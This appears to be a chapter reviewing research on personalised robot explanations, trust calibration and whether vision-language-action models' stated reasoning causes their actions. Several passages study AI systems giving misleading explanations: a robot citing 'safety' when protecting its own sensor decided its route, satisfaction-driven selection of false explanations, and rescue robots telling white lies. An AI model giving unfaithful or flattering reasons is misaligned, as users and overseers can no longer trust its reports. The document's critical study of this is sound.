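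### Spotting bad advice from a car

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025; first presented in 2024), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, measured both preference and performance in a driving simulator. The car drove itself through a seven-by-seven-block city, and a person told it which way to go at each junction. Roadblocks left only one best route to the goal. The person had a small map showing the goal but didn't know where the roadblocks were, so the car's advice was useful.

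At each junction the car suggested a direction and gave a reason. About 30% of the time it suggested the opposite of the best direction, and its reason then contained a giveaway. The researchers told participants that the car was malfunctioning whenever it considered things like the weather or the radio, and that they should then do the opposite of what it suggested. The giveaway looked different in each form:

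- In a sentence, the car might say that it wanted to turn because of the president's motorcade. A sound reason would mention construction work or the shortest path.
- In a *feature-importance map*, another name for a saliency map, the car highlighted the sky.
- In a decision tree, the highlighted path went through an irrelevant check, such as whether it was rush hour.

The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, so the results are about the forms of explanation, not how well software can generate them.

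In the first study, 30 people each completed three journeys with each form. They ranked sentences highest, then maps, then trees (p < 0.001 for each pair). They also accepted bad advice less often with sentences than with maps (p = 0.002). Trees took the longest to read, but people made fewer consecutive mistakes with them than with either of the other forms. The researchers suggest that trees helped people see what they had just got wrong.

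Participants did not reliably perform best with the form of explanation they liked best. Those who preferred maps, for example, did not do better with maps. But the study had only 30 participants, divided by favourite form, so it could easily have missed a modest link between preference and performance.

The task was also narrower than understanding a robot's criteria, because participants only had to notice a clue they had been taught. The word "weather" in a sentence is probably easier to spot than a coloured patch of sky. Some participants memorised the acceptable explanations, so for the next study the researchers raised the number of possible sentences from 6 to 47. Others recognised bad advice and followed it anyway, because it pointed towards the goal and they hoped the road would be clear this time.

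The argument for personalising explanations depends on how much people differ in which form suits them. In *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study*, Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023) found that over a quarter of the first 17 participants did at least as well with another form of explanation as with sentences, and concluded that no single form was best for everyone.

However, a result like this can easily arise by chance. Suppose everyone does better with sentences, accepting 20% of bad advice given in a sentence and 30% of bad advice given with a map. If each person receives ten bad suggestions in each form, about 40% of people will still do at least as well with the map.

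### Balancing what people like against what helps them

For the second study, Silva and colleagues built a car that chose the form at each junction. For each form, the car counts how often the person says yes or no to seeing more explanations like it, and how often the person takes a right or wrong turn after seeing it. It turns each set of counts into a penalty:

penalty = (negatives × total / positives) / (number of forms with at least one negative)

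The researchers describe the penalty this way in their text, but their printed equation uses the negatives instead of the total. The car then picks each form with a probability proportional to exp(−penalty).

Suppose someone has seen each form six times. They like maps best but take the most wrong turns with them:

| | Sentence | Map | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times the person said no | 2 | 1 | 3 |
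| Wrong turns | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of each form, from preference only | 31% | 57% | 12% |
| Chance of each form, from performance only | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| Balanced, when the car expects a right turn | 37% | 48% | 15% |
| Balanced, when the car expects a wrong turn | 52% | 21% | 27% |

The balanced rows mix the two rows above them:

balanced chance = λ × preference chance + (1 − λ) × performance chance

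The number λ should be high when the person is likely to choose correctly anyway, since the car then risks little by showing them what they like. A neural network predicts which way the person will turn, using information such as the positions of the car, the goal and the nearest roadblock. If the most probable turn is correct, λ is its probability. If that turn is wrong, λ is one minus its probability. The last two rows of the table assume that the most probable turn has a probability of 0.8 in each case, so λ is 0.8 and then 0.2.

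People take different routes, so the network also receives a *personal embedding*, a list of numbers that represents one person's habits. The researchers trained the network on earlier participants and then froze it. As a new person drives, the car adjusts only that person's embedding and a similar one for the current journey, which takes much less data than retraining the whole network. The car uses the embedding to help predict where the person will go, and the counts to work out which forms of explanation they like and do well with.

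The rule for λ gives odd results when the network's confidence is low. Suppose the network gives a wrong turn a probability of 40%, the right turn 35% and another wrong turn 25%. A mistake is likely, yet λ is 0.6 and the car leans towards what the person likes. If the right turn had the 40% probability instead, λ would be 0.4 and the car would lean the other way. Setting λ to the probability of the right turn in every case would avoid this.

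The car also needs access to the correct turn, both to count mistakes and to set λ. In the simulator it always had this information, even when it gave bad advice. Silva and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a real car could get the correct turn from satellite navigation. This would be harder for the coffee robot, because the right route often depends on what its user values, and no outside source can supply that.

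### What the balanced car achieved

The second study had 60 participants. After a practice journey and two journeys in which the car gathered data, each person made three journeys with the balanced car and three with a car that chose explanations in one other way. The researchers varied which car came first.

| Balanced car compared with | People | Bad advice accepted | Extra steps | Preference afterwards |
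|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 12 | Less (p = 0.018) | Fewer (p = 0.038) | No significant difference (p = 0.117) |
| Random choice | 12 | Less (p = 0.033) | No significant difference (p = 0.153) | Higher (p = 0.036) |
| Performance only | 24 | No significant difference (p = 0.146) | No significant difference (p = 0.314) | No significant difference (p = 0.959) |
| Sentences only | 12 | No significant difference (p = 0.869) | No significant difference (p = 0.377) | No significant difference (p = 0.825) |

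People gave the preference-only car more positive feedback at the junctions (p = 0.020), but they accepted more of its bad advice and took longer routes. They did not rate it significantly higher afterwards. Choosing explanations based only on what users say they like can therefore lead them to make worse decisions.

The study found no significant difference between the balanced car and the one that ignored preferences, so it provides no evidence that taking preferences into account helped. Silva and colleagues found that people didn't feel ignored when they kept getting a form of explanation they had rejected, as long as they seemed to be making progress.

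The car that only used sentences also did about as well. The researchers conclude that balancing will not do worse than the best single form, and that it saves designers from running a study to find out which form that is. The first conclusion is too strong for a test of 12 people, which could miss a considerable difference. The second doesn't quite fit their car, because they had trained its network partly on data from the first study.

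The significant results all have p-values between 0.018 and 0.038. They come from 20 tests, apparently with no correction for multiple comparisons, so about one significant result would be expected by chance alone. The researchers estimate that they would have needed over 240 participants to settle all the comparisons.

### Predicting behaviour from text or a tree

In a larger study, *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024; first version 2023) asked 231 people recruited online to predict what a simulated car would do, which is closer to understanding its criteria. Each participant received the car's rules for driving on a three-lane highway as a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented text, or a short program of if-else statements. All four contained the same information.

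Participants first watched the car drive for a minute. They then saw four short clips, predicted what the car would do next in each, and said how confident they were. Then they answered the same questions again with the explanation in front of them. Each right answer added the person's confidence, a value from 0.2 to 1, to their total for that round, and each wrong answer subtracted it. The final score was the total with the explanation minus the total without it, so it could range from −8 to 8.

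People given the tree scored 2.5 points higher than people given the simplified text (p < 0.001) and got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right. People given the program scored 1.4 points higher than those given the simplified text (p < 0.05). Yet people rated the simplified text more useful than the tree (p < 0.05) or the program (p < 0.001).

Trees did better here than they had in the first driving study, probably because the two tasks were different. A sentence about one junction is quick to read and contains everything the person needs for that decision. The text about the highway had to cover every situation, so readers had to find the relevant parts. With the tree, they could follow a single path of at most three checks. A sentence may be best for a user who wants to know why the coffee robot took route B today, while a tree might be better for someone deciding whether to leave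 the robot alone in a room full of visitors.

People with little computer science experience did relatively better with the simplified text, so the tree's advantage may be smaller for them. The size of this effect is uncertain because only 46 participants reported any computer science experience. Whether people described themselves as visual or verbal learners made no significant difference to how well they predicted or how they rated the explanations, so a robot may gain nothing by asking users what kind of learner they are.

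Tambwekar and Gombolay also varied how the first video ended. Half the participants saw the car reach a finish line and half saw it crash, although the same rules controlled it in both videos. Those who saw the crash rated the car less favourably but predicted its behaviour just as well. A low rating may therefore be a reaction to the robot's performance, and changing the form of its explanations wouldn't fix that.

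### Letting users choose the settings

A robot can avoid guessing what its users like by asking them. Boggess, Chen and Feng (2020), in *Towards Personalized Explanation of Robot Path Planning via User Feedback*, gave users four settings for a robot that crosses a grid:

| Setting | What it controls | Most popular choice, out of 88 people |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Whether the robot looks for the shortest route, the safest, or both | Shortest (45) |
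| Locality | Which part of the route it explains | The whole route (67) |
| Specificity | Whether it explains every step or only the important ones | Every step (69) |
| Corpus | Whether it speaks of lefts and rights or of landmarks | Lefts and rights (77) |

The program works out which steps the settings cover and fills in a template for each one. Depending on the settings, the robot may list every move by grid number or say only that it will follow the corridor from the start to the landmark and on to the destination. If a user changes the objective, the program checks that they want a new route; for any other change, it checks that they only want a different explanation of the same route.

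The 88 participants, recruited online, compared these explanations with a basic one in nine situations. They were more satisfied with the personalised explanations (p = 0.012) but did not report understanding them any better (p = 0.5). At the end, 92% said they preferred the personalised explanations overall, although participants had picked them in only 57% of the individual comparisons. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people liked having control over what they saw.

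Some of that satisfaction may have come from being given a reason rather than from personalisation. The personalised explanations gave a reason, such as that a move led to the shortest route, while the basic ones only stated the move. The researchers could have separated the two effects by showing people explanations made with someone else's settings.

On three of the four settings, at least three-quarters of participants chose the same option, so a designer could have satisfied most of them with good defaults. Choices varied more on the fourth setting, the objective, which changes the route as well as the explanation.

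Still, 53 people changed their settings at least once, making 178 changes in total. Some were probably just trying out the menus. Others may have wanted different explanations for different maps, and a robot that learned one fixed preference for each person would miss this.

### Remembering what the user already knows

A user who works with a robot for months doesn't need to hear the same explanation every time. In *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025) give the robot a separate memory for each person. The memory lists what that person has learned about the robot, for example that it cannot reach everything on the table.

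The most successful version works like this:

1. A language model writes a full explanation from the robot's recent records.
2. The program searches the user's memory for entries with a similar meaning and ignores any whose similarity falls below a threshold.
3. It estimates how likely the user is to remember each entry it finds, using the forgetting curve P = exp(−λt). Here t is the time since the robot last explained the point, and λ sets how fast this type of user forgets.
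4. If it found anything, a second request tells the language model what the user probably knows and how short to make the explanation. Otherwise the user gets the full version.
5. Afterwards, a language model extracts the points that the explanation covered and adds them to the memory.

If the user has a 90% chance of remembering a point after a week, the formula gives about a 64% chance after 30 days, so the robot goes back to longer explanations as time passes. This improves on the kitchen robot described earlier, which never explained the same surprise twice.

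The researchers simulated conversations with a kitchen robot and a hospital robot, each version tested 140 times. A good version should shorten explanations of familiar topics and leave new ones alone. These were the average reductions in length a week after the first conversation, with the same middle threshold for all three searches:

| What the robot retrieves from memory | Familiar topic | New topic |
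|---|---|---|
| Everything, in a single request | 66% | 65% |
| Entries similar to the user's question | 35% | 32% |
| Entries similar to the robot's records | 46% | 26% |
| Entries similar to the full explanation | 39% | 2.5% |

Searching with the user's question works badly because the same question can have different answers. If a user asks why the robot didn't pick up the apple, the robot may not have seen the apple or may not have been able to reach it. The robot can identify the relevant entries only after working out the answer. Even then, the best version retrieved only about half of them, so it sometimes repeated more than necessary.

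These tests involved no people, so they show that the program shortens the right explanations but not that users benefit. The memory records what the robot has said, which a user may have misheard or misunderstood. The robot would then shorten later explanations for someone who needs longer ones. Gebellí and colleagues plan a long-term study with users and recognise that the robot's estimates need checking against what people have learned.

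A user's memory of an explanation can also go out of date because the robot has changed. Suppose the coffee robot tells its user that it weights speed and clearance equally, then lowers the weight on speed after the user objects to a route. The user still remembers the old explanation, but the robot should now give the new weights in full, however recent the old entry is.

### Goals, beliefs and the age of the listener

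Some researchers have adapted the content of explanations to groups of people. *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2017) compared explanations that cite the robot's goals with ones that cite its beliefs, using 19 children and 19 adults at a camp for families of children with diabetes. A small humanoid robot described nine things it had done to help an imaginary child called Jimmy manage his diabetes, and offered both kinds of explanation for each. If it had told Jimmy to take sugar, for example, it might cite its goal of teaching him to cope with low blood sugar, or its belief that he did not yet know how to correct it. Participants picked the explanation that best helped them understand the action.

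Adults preferred goals more strongly than children did (p = 0.042), but both groups usually chose them. The median adult chose the goal in seven of the nine cases and the median child in six. A robot that always gave the goal would therefore have suited most people in both groups, and adapting its explanations to age would have changed very little.

The people in the 2025 survey did not find it very useful to be told the kitchen robot's overall goal, probably because they had set it themselves. Jimmy's robot, by contrast, chose what to teach him. The listener's existing knowledge may therefore matter more than their age when choosing an explanation.

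A robot can also explain an action by giving both its goal and its belief. In *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition* (2024), Kopecka, Such and Luck had 468 people rate explanations of 28 actions by a household robot. Each explanation gave a goal, a belief or both, or only repeated the action. People generally found the combination most useful. Giving both adds only one clause, and the robot doesn't have to work out which kind each user prefers.

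Kopecka and colleagues also looked for traits that predict which explanations people find useful. People with a positive attitude to the robot gave higher ratings to every kind of explanation, so knowing a user's attitude doesn't help a robot choose between them. To choose, the robot needs to know a trait that affects which explanation the user rates highest.

These were all ratings, and an explanation may affect behaviour differently. Kaptein reports in the later doctoral thesis *Explaining Robot Behaviour* that children can follow a robot's suggestions more often when it gives no explanation, which may be good or bad depending on the suggestions.

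### When one good explanation is enough

Personalising the form of explanation is useful only if it works better than the best single form for everyone, and the possible gain may be small. Suppose 80% of users decide best with sentences and 20% with maps, and each person makes the right decision 90% of the time with their better form and 80% of the time with the other. A robot that always uses sentences would average 88%. A robot that gave every user their better form would average 90%, but one that chose correctly for only three-quarters of users would average 87.5%. In this example, personalising improves decisions only if the robot chooses correctly for more than 80% of users.

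It would seldom have enough data for that. In the example above, ten bad suggestions in each form were too few to identify the better form reliably, and a dependable robot makes far fewer mistakes for its users to catch. Pooling data from many users would help, as it did for the network in the driving study, but pooled data mostly shows what people have in common.

Recent studies don't suggest that choosing a form of explanation for each user would bring large gains. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compared three designs for a robot's explanations, and one of them received the best average ratings for both satisfaction and trust. After correction for multiple tests, people rated it significantly more complete than one of the others (p = 0.046), but the difference in dependability was not significant (p = 0.134). The study measured people's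 opinions, not their decisions, but the top-rated design is a reasonable default.

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) found that experienced gamers scored no better with an agent that explained itself, in text or aloud, than with one that didn't (114 against 125 points, p = 0.136). They may have improved faster from session to session, but this wasn't significant either (p = 0.087). Only 24 people received explanations, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Whether the explanations came as text or speech did affect how strong a bond people felt with the agent.

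The best form may also depend more on the task than on the person. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) studied people who shared control of a robot with its software. When putting items on shelves, 52% preferred a detailed visual display and 24% a sparse one, but when sorting, 16% preferred the detailed display and 48% the sparse one. A robot that learned during shelving that a user likes detail could easily choose the wrong display when that user started sorting. Adapting to the task also needs no data about the individual, because a designer can test each task in advance.

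A user's needs can also change. Someone who finds decision trees confusing in the first week may read them easily by the fourth, and the robot can discover this only if it still shows them trees occasionally. The penalty used by Silva and colleagues would work badly over a long period, because it grows with the number of explanations as well as with the proportion that fail. Suppose a user has taken 10 wrong turns after 60 sentences and 3 after 6 maps. Before the final division, the penalty is 10 × 60 / 50 = 12 for sentences and 3 × 6 / 3 = 6 for maps. The car would favour maps, although the user goes wrong three times as often with them. This matters less over a few journeys, when the counts are small and similar. For longer use, the car should compare failure rates and give recent results more weight.

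A robot could also respond to signs of difficulty as they appear. *I don't know anything about laptops!* (2026), a study of software that advises shoppers, proposes giving more detail when people ask for it, seem confused, or reveal in conversation how much they know. A robot that did this would not have to rely on an old estimate of the user's expertise, though it might mistake a distracted user for a confused one.

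Personalising explanations is much easier to justify when a user cannot use the common form at all. A blind user needs speech, and someone who doesn't share a language with the robot may need pictures. The user or a carer can tell the robot about these needs once, before it starts work, so it doesn't have to infer them from a history of mistakes.

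## Whether the stated reason is the real reason

A robot that chooses explanations by how much users like them could settle on a reason that played no part in its decision. Even if the coffee robot took route B for another reason, most users will probably believe it when it says it did so to keep clear of people, since that is why they would have taken route B themselves.

An explanation's *faithfulness* is how accurately it states what produced the decision. Its *plausibility* is how convincing it seems to the listener. Users can't judge faithfulness from one action and one explanation, so a high satisfaction rating is evidence only of plausibility.

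*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) measures how faithful language models' explanations are by comparing the concepts an explanation implies were influential with those that actually influenced the answer. To identify the concepts that did, the researchers use a second language model to change concepts in the question, then check how the answer changes. Some explanations of medical answers misrepresented which evidence had mattered. A similar test for the coffee robot would be to put a coat stand by the window in place of the person. If the robot still takes route B, it wasn't choosing that route because a person was there.

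### What ties the words to the decision

The stated reason is closest to the real reason when a planner reports its own weights. The robot fills in a template with the numbers it used to choose, so the explanation is faithful unless the program has a bug or uses an outdated copy of those numbers. But the explanation covers only what is in the calculation, so it can show that clearance has a large weight but not why the designer made it large.

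A robot that has learned its policy may have no weights to report, so a program has to fit an explanation to its behaviour afterwards. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method that needs only observations of states and actions. It represents a decision as a path of simple checks, and a language model puts the path into words. The checks connect this explanation to the decision by reproducing what the robot did. If everyone in the training rooms was sitting down, a rule about people and a rule about chairs would fit the robot's behaviour equally well, and the explanation could name either.

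Sreedharan and colleagues note that one could call such reconstructions a form of lying, because the robot never used the model it describes. That seems too harsh if the robot presents the explanation as an approximation.

A language model can also write the explanation from the robot's logs, as in the personalised explanations by Gebellí and colleagues. Their framework assumes that the log extract already contains the root causes. The model is instructed to keep the "core idea" when it shortens an explanation, but no later step checks whether it did. The system in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos and Ahsan, 2026) ties its explanations more closely to recorded facts. It first reasons over an ontology, a formal description of concepts and how they relate, to build a contrastive account of events. The language model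 then only makes that account concise and conversational.

If the language model is given only camera images, it has no record of the decision. It can describe what a sensible robot would have been avoiding, and that explanation is likely to be plausible whether or not it is true.

### Editing the reasoning to see whether the movement changes

*Vision-language-action models* are neural networks that map images and written instructions to movements. Some write out their reasoning before they act and use that text as an input when choosing the movement. The written reasoning could therefore help cause the action, which an explanation written afterwards cannot do. Researchers test this by replacing the text, keeping the images the same, and measuring how the movement changes.

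Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four driving models. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler, or rewrote the decision, for example by turning a nudge to the left into a nudge to the right. Because any new wording might shift the car's planned path a little, they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase with the same meaning. These are the average shifts in metres, beside the effect of blanking the cameras:

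| Model | Text deleted | Meaningless filler | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Alpamayo-1.5 responded mainly to the meaning, but even its largest shift was only 19.5% of the shift from blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly linked to the driving. The comparison with blank cameras may be too demanding, though, because a car that fully followed an instruction to nudge right might move less than a metre sideways.

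The researchers also checked whether the cars went the way their unedited reasoning said they would. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes on the same test set, and Alpamayo-1.5 in only 71 of 155, about as often as expected by chance. The researchers looked only at where each path ended, so some of Alpamayo's apparent failures may be cases where the car moved slightly to avoid an obstacle and then returned to its lane. AutoVLA's reasoning usually matched its turns, but editing that reasoning had little effect on them, probably because the same images and driving instructions determined both. A passenger could use AutoVLA's explanations to predict the next turn, but not to learn what caused it.

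Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found the same difference between reasoning that matches behaviour and reasoning that causes it in a driving simulator. ORION's reasoning generally matched its changes of speed better than Alpamayo's did. The researchers then took a piece of ORION's own reasoning that had made it brake and inserted it at every step of another drive. This shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres, so the effect did not come from the text's meaning.

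Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of its reasoning text. When the researchers inserted reasoning about a stopped car on an empty road, it braked, and after 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20 metres less than usual. When they inserted reasoning that the road was clear, it hit a simulated pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three out of four. The same text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. These effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads, because Alpamayo had not trained on this simulator's images and may have relied more on the text.

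*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a scene in which contradictory reasoning did not change Alpamayo 1.5's path at all. One scene can't outweigh the other experiments, but it fits the result with the stopped car. A model's reasoning can apparently affect its action in some scenes but not in others, so a single faithfulness score for the whole model could be misleading.

The pedestrian trials also show that faithful reasoning carries a risk, because if the text controls the car, a mistake in the text can cause a crash. Correcting mistakes should then improve the driving, and Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, found some evidence that it does. They trained a separate model to steer Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning as it was generated, which raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%. In 300 difficult simulated drives, the share that ended in a collision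 fell from 15.3% to 10.7% (from 46 drives to 32). In the other 588 drives, the published percentages imply that collisions rose slightly, from 98 drives to 104, and the overall change was not significant.

### One robot arm, two different answers

Karnik and colleagues had less success with DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. When its reasoning included an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper moved accordingly 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and otherwise barely moved. The opposite movements are more worrying than the cases where the gripper barely moved, which are hard to interpret because an arm may need to travel before it can grasp.

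The researchers then replaced the arm's written reasoning in 100 simulated tasks. The arm succeeded in 86% of them with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. They saw no sign that correct reasoning helped more than gibberish, but with only 100 tasks they couldn't rule out effects of up to about ten percentage points in either direction.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, tested the same model and found a large effect. They changed the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". Each row below covers 600 attempts at ten tasks:

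| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

When the instruction was wrong, the correct reasoning text raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points, and it helped on all ten tasks (p = 0.001). The text must therefore have influenced what the arm did.

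The two results are compatible. All ten of Trinh and colleagues' tasks took place in the same scene, so the camera image didn't show which task the arm was supposed to do. When the instruction was wrong, the right goal appeared only in the reasoning. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction correct, so the arm didn't need the reasoning. In Trinh and colleagues' earlier tests on three other sets of tasks, where language mattered less, naming the wrong object in the reasoning lowered success by only 3 to 6 points.

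In ordinary use the instruction is usually correct, so the reasoning may often be redundant. A user who reads the reasoning would learn which object the arm is reaching for, but shouldn't assume that the stated steps produced the movement.

### Training a robot to match its words

A designer can try to fix a mismatch between what a robot says and what it does. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes a method that checks possible movements against the robot's written plan while the robot is running and picks those that follow it, so the plan helps determine what the robot does.

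Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, trained a driving model with rewards for consistent reasoning. A second model, Pinocchio, checked whether the description matched the scene, the justification followed from the description, the chosen manoeuvre followed from the justification, and the path carried out both. On German roads, 61.4% of the trained model's outputs passed every check, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate driving. The model rewarded for consistency had an average path error about 4% larger.

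The researchers prove that faithful reasoning, as they define it, always passes such checks if the checks are accurate. Their definition requires that overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" makes the car turn right, and that the camera image cannot restore the original decision. Unfaithful reasoning can also pass the checks, because a model could choose its path directly from the image and write a consistent justification alongside it.

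Some of Pinocchio's improvement may come from learning what Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts, because Gemini both labelled its training examples and scored the final outputs. In a separate test with hazards edited into 66 scenes, Pinocchio detected the hazard and responded for the right reason in 7.6% of cases (about five scenes), compared with 4.5% to 4.6% (about three scenes) for the other models.

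### Whether tailoring invites misleading explanations

A robot that fits its explanations to the listener has more opportunities to mislead. The argument for worrying about this has three premises:

1. A tailored explanation leaves things out.
2. The program that selects it earns its reward when the user is satisfied or accepts the decision.
3. The listener cannot check what is missing.

If all three hold, the robot will tend to leave out whatever users would dislike, and nobody will notice.

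Explanations unavoidably leave things out, usually without harm. However, Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a minimally complete explanation may be short because it relies on the user's false belief. A user who wrongly thinks the lift is broken will accept that the robot takes the ramp, so the robot never tells them that it isn't allowed in the lift. The omission does harm only when the user later acts on the false belief, for example by sending the robot upstairs.

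Only some systems are rewarded purely for satisfying users. The scouts in Yuan and colleagues' game chose templates by satisfaction ratings, while the balanced car by Silva and colleagues also counted wrong turns. Rewarding satisfaction can distort explanations even if nobody intends it. Suppose each explanation a language model writes has an independent 10% chance of being false but more appealing than any true one. A robot that uses the first explanation gives a false one 10% of the time. A robot that generates ten and picks the most appealing gives a false one about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10).

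Letting the robot select only from true statements would help, but only where the statements can be checked. In this example, a filter that caught nine out of ten false candidates would reduce the 65% to about 10%. Model reconciliation has a similar rule, since each correction must bring the user's picture closer to the robot's. A filter can check statements against a planner's weights or a logging system's records, but a vision-language-action model has no list of its real reasons. The filter also can't stop a robot from choosing the most flattering of several true statements.

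Listeners can test a stated reason to some extent by checking the predictions it leads to. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes such a test for language models. Participants see a question and the model's answer, guess how the model will answer a follow-up question, and then guess again after reading an explanation. For a robot, the follow-up has to be a situation in which the stated reason and the suspected real one would lead to different actions. Users may rarely encounter such a situation at home, so designers should run these tests before selling the robot.

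Users who doubt a robot's stated reason can also ask follow-up questions, such as "would you still have gone round if your sensor had been covered?" A robot with explicit weights can answer by setting one weight to zero and planning again, but a robot that gets its answers from a language model may give another plausible answer without planning again.

### A robot that protects its sensor

Suppose the coffee robot has a fragile sensor on its front that people might knock. Its weights are 0.4 for speed, 0.5 for protecting the sensor and 0.1 for people's safety. It measures both kinds of protection by its clearance from people, so routes A and B have the same scores as before. Removing one criterion at a time shows which one decided the route:

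| Criteria in the calculation | B's lead over A | Route taken |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.16 | B |
| Without people's safety | 0.10 | B |
| Without protecting the sensor | −0.14 | A |

The robot tells its user that it kept its distance "for safety". People's safety does have a weight, so the statement isn't simply false. Sreedharan and colleagues reserve the word "lie" for information the agent knows is false, so by their standard the robot may not have lied. But people's safety made no difference to the route. If someone fits a hard cover over the sensor so that the robot no longer needs to protect it, the robot will take route A and pass close to people, while a user who believed the explanation would expect route B.

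"For safety" would be a fair simplification if the robot needed the sensor to detect people and refused to drive near them without it. The explanation would skip a step, but the user would still expect the right behaviour. It would be deception if whoever chose the wording knew that the robot would drive close to people with the sensor covered, and chose "safety" because users like that reason. If a language model wrote the sentence from camera images and nobody knew it was wrong, it would be a mistake, but it would become deception if the designers found out and kept it.

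In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) asked 147 people about similar cases in an imaginary rescue mission. In one, several piles of rubble block the obvious path. An accurate explanation of the detour would list every pile, but falsely saying that a particular door is blocked would be enough to satisfy a teammate. Participants were fairly receptive to this white lie. Their approval disappeared when they were told the teammate would find out, except among those who imagined lying to a robot.

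Participants were more positive about a true summary, that two parts of the building have no connection on that side, even though the planner hadn't reasoned in those terms. Only 15% opposed it when both teammates were human, and support was about ten points higher when a robot gave the explanation. The summary is true and justifies the detour, so a teammate who relies on it won't be misled. Support for it is therefore not support for saying "for safety", which is also a convenient description that the planner didn't use.

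The rescue scenarios also gave people a reason to accept a lie, since it saved time and helped the team, whereas the coffee robot would gain only the user's approval by lying. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that even when a lie would help, the robot may be wrong about the facts, and that people could judge it more harshly than if it had made an honest mistake. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?*, a paper on negotiation, makes the answer depend on whether the setting invites trust. People may expect some bluffing when they haggle, but someone who asks a household robot for its reasons has good cause to expect the truth.

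Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare such cases to doctors withholding information from patients, a practice that has lost much of its support among doctors and patients alike. They ask what a patient is consenting to if the doctor hasn't told the whole truth, and cite a 2004 case in which a court ruled against a surgeon for not mentioning a 1–2% risk of paralysis. Similarly, a parent's permission for the coffee robot to drive around small children may depend on the reason the robot gave.

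The robot could say, "I kept my distance mainly to protect my sensor." Users might like this less than "for safety", but it would give the parent a reason to ask what the robot does when the cover is on.

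## Whether explanations lead to warranted trust

Studies of robot explanations often measure only whether trust went up, but more trust is an improvement only if the robot deserves it. A good explanation can also lower trust. For example, a parent who learns that the coffee robot keeps its distance mainly to protect its sensor has good reason to trust it less around small children.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

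*Trust* is an attitude, a person's expectation that the robot will do well at something that matters to them. *Reliance* is behaviour, such as following the robot's advice or letting it cross a room alone. People can follow a robot they distrust because they have no time to think, or check the work of one they trust because a mistake would be serious. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by counting how often people do what the robot recommends, which many call *compliance*.

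*Calibrated trust* is high where the robot is reliable and low where it is not. A user with calibrated trust might leave the coffee robot alone in an empty room but walk beside it in a crowded one. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) uses the standard terms for the two ways trust can be miscalibrated. *Disuse* is not using a robot that is better suited to the task than the person, and *misuse* is relying on one that is worse suited. *Inappropriate compliance* is accepting a robot's wrong advice.

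Suppose the coffee robot tells its user before each delivery whether it needs an escort, and the user decides whether to go along. Over 100 deliveries, the robot's advice is right 80 times. These invented figures show how two different explanations could change what the user does:

| Explanation | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
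|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 72 |
| Reassuring | 66 | 14 | 19 | 1 | 67 |
| Easy to check | 74 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 90 |

The user accepts the robot's advice 68 times without an explanation and 85 times with the reassuring one. Researchers who measured only trust or compliance would rate the reassuring explanation the best of the three, although it leads to the worst decisions.

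A user who accepted all of the robot's advice would make 80 correct decisions, more than the user who got no explanation and tried to judge each case. When a robot is usually right, extra trust can therefore improve the average decision even if the user is no better at spotting mistakes. But the user who accepted everything would also follow all 20 pieces of wrong advice, and one of them might lead to hot coffee being spilled on a child.

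### A scout with a faulty camera

Wang and colleagues tested whether explanations help people decide when to follow an unreliable robot. Participants recruited online searched eight buildings in a simulated town on each of three missions. A robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous. The participant then chose whether to spend time putting on protective gear. Anyone who met danger without it died in the simulation, and the search started again.

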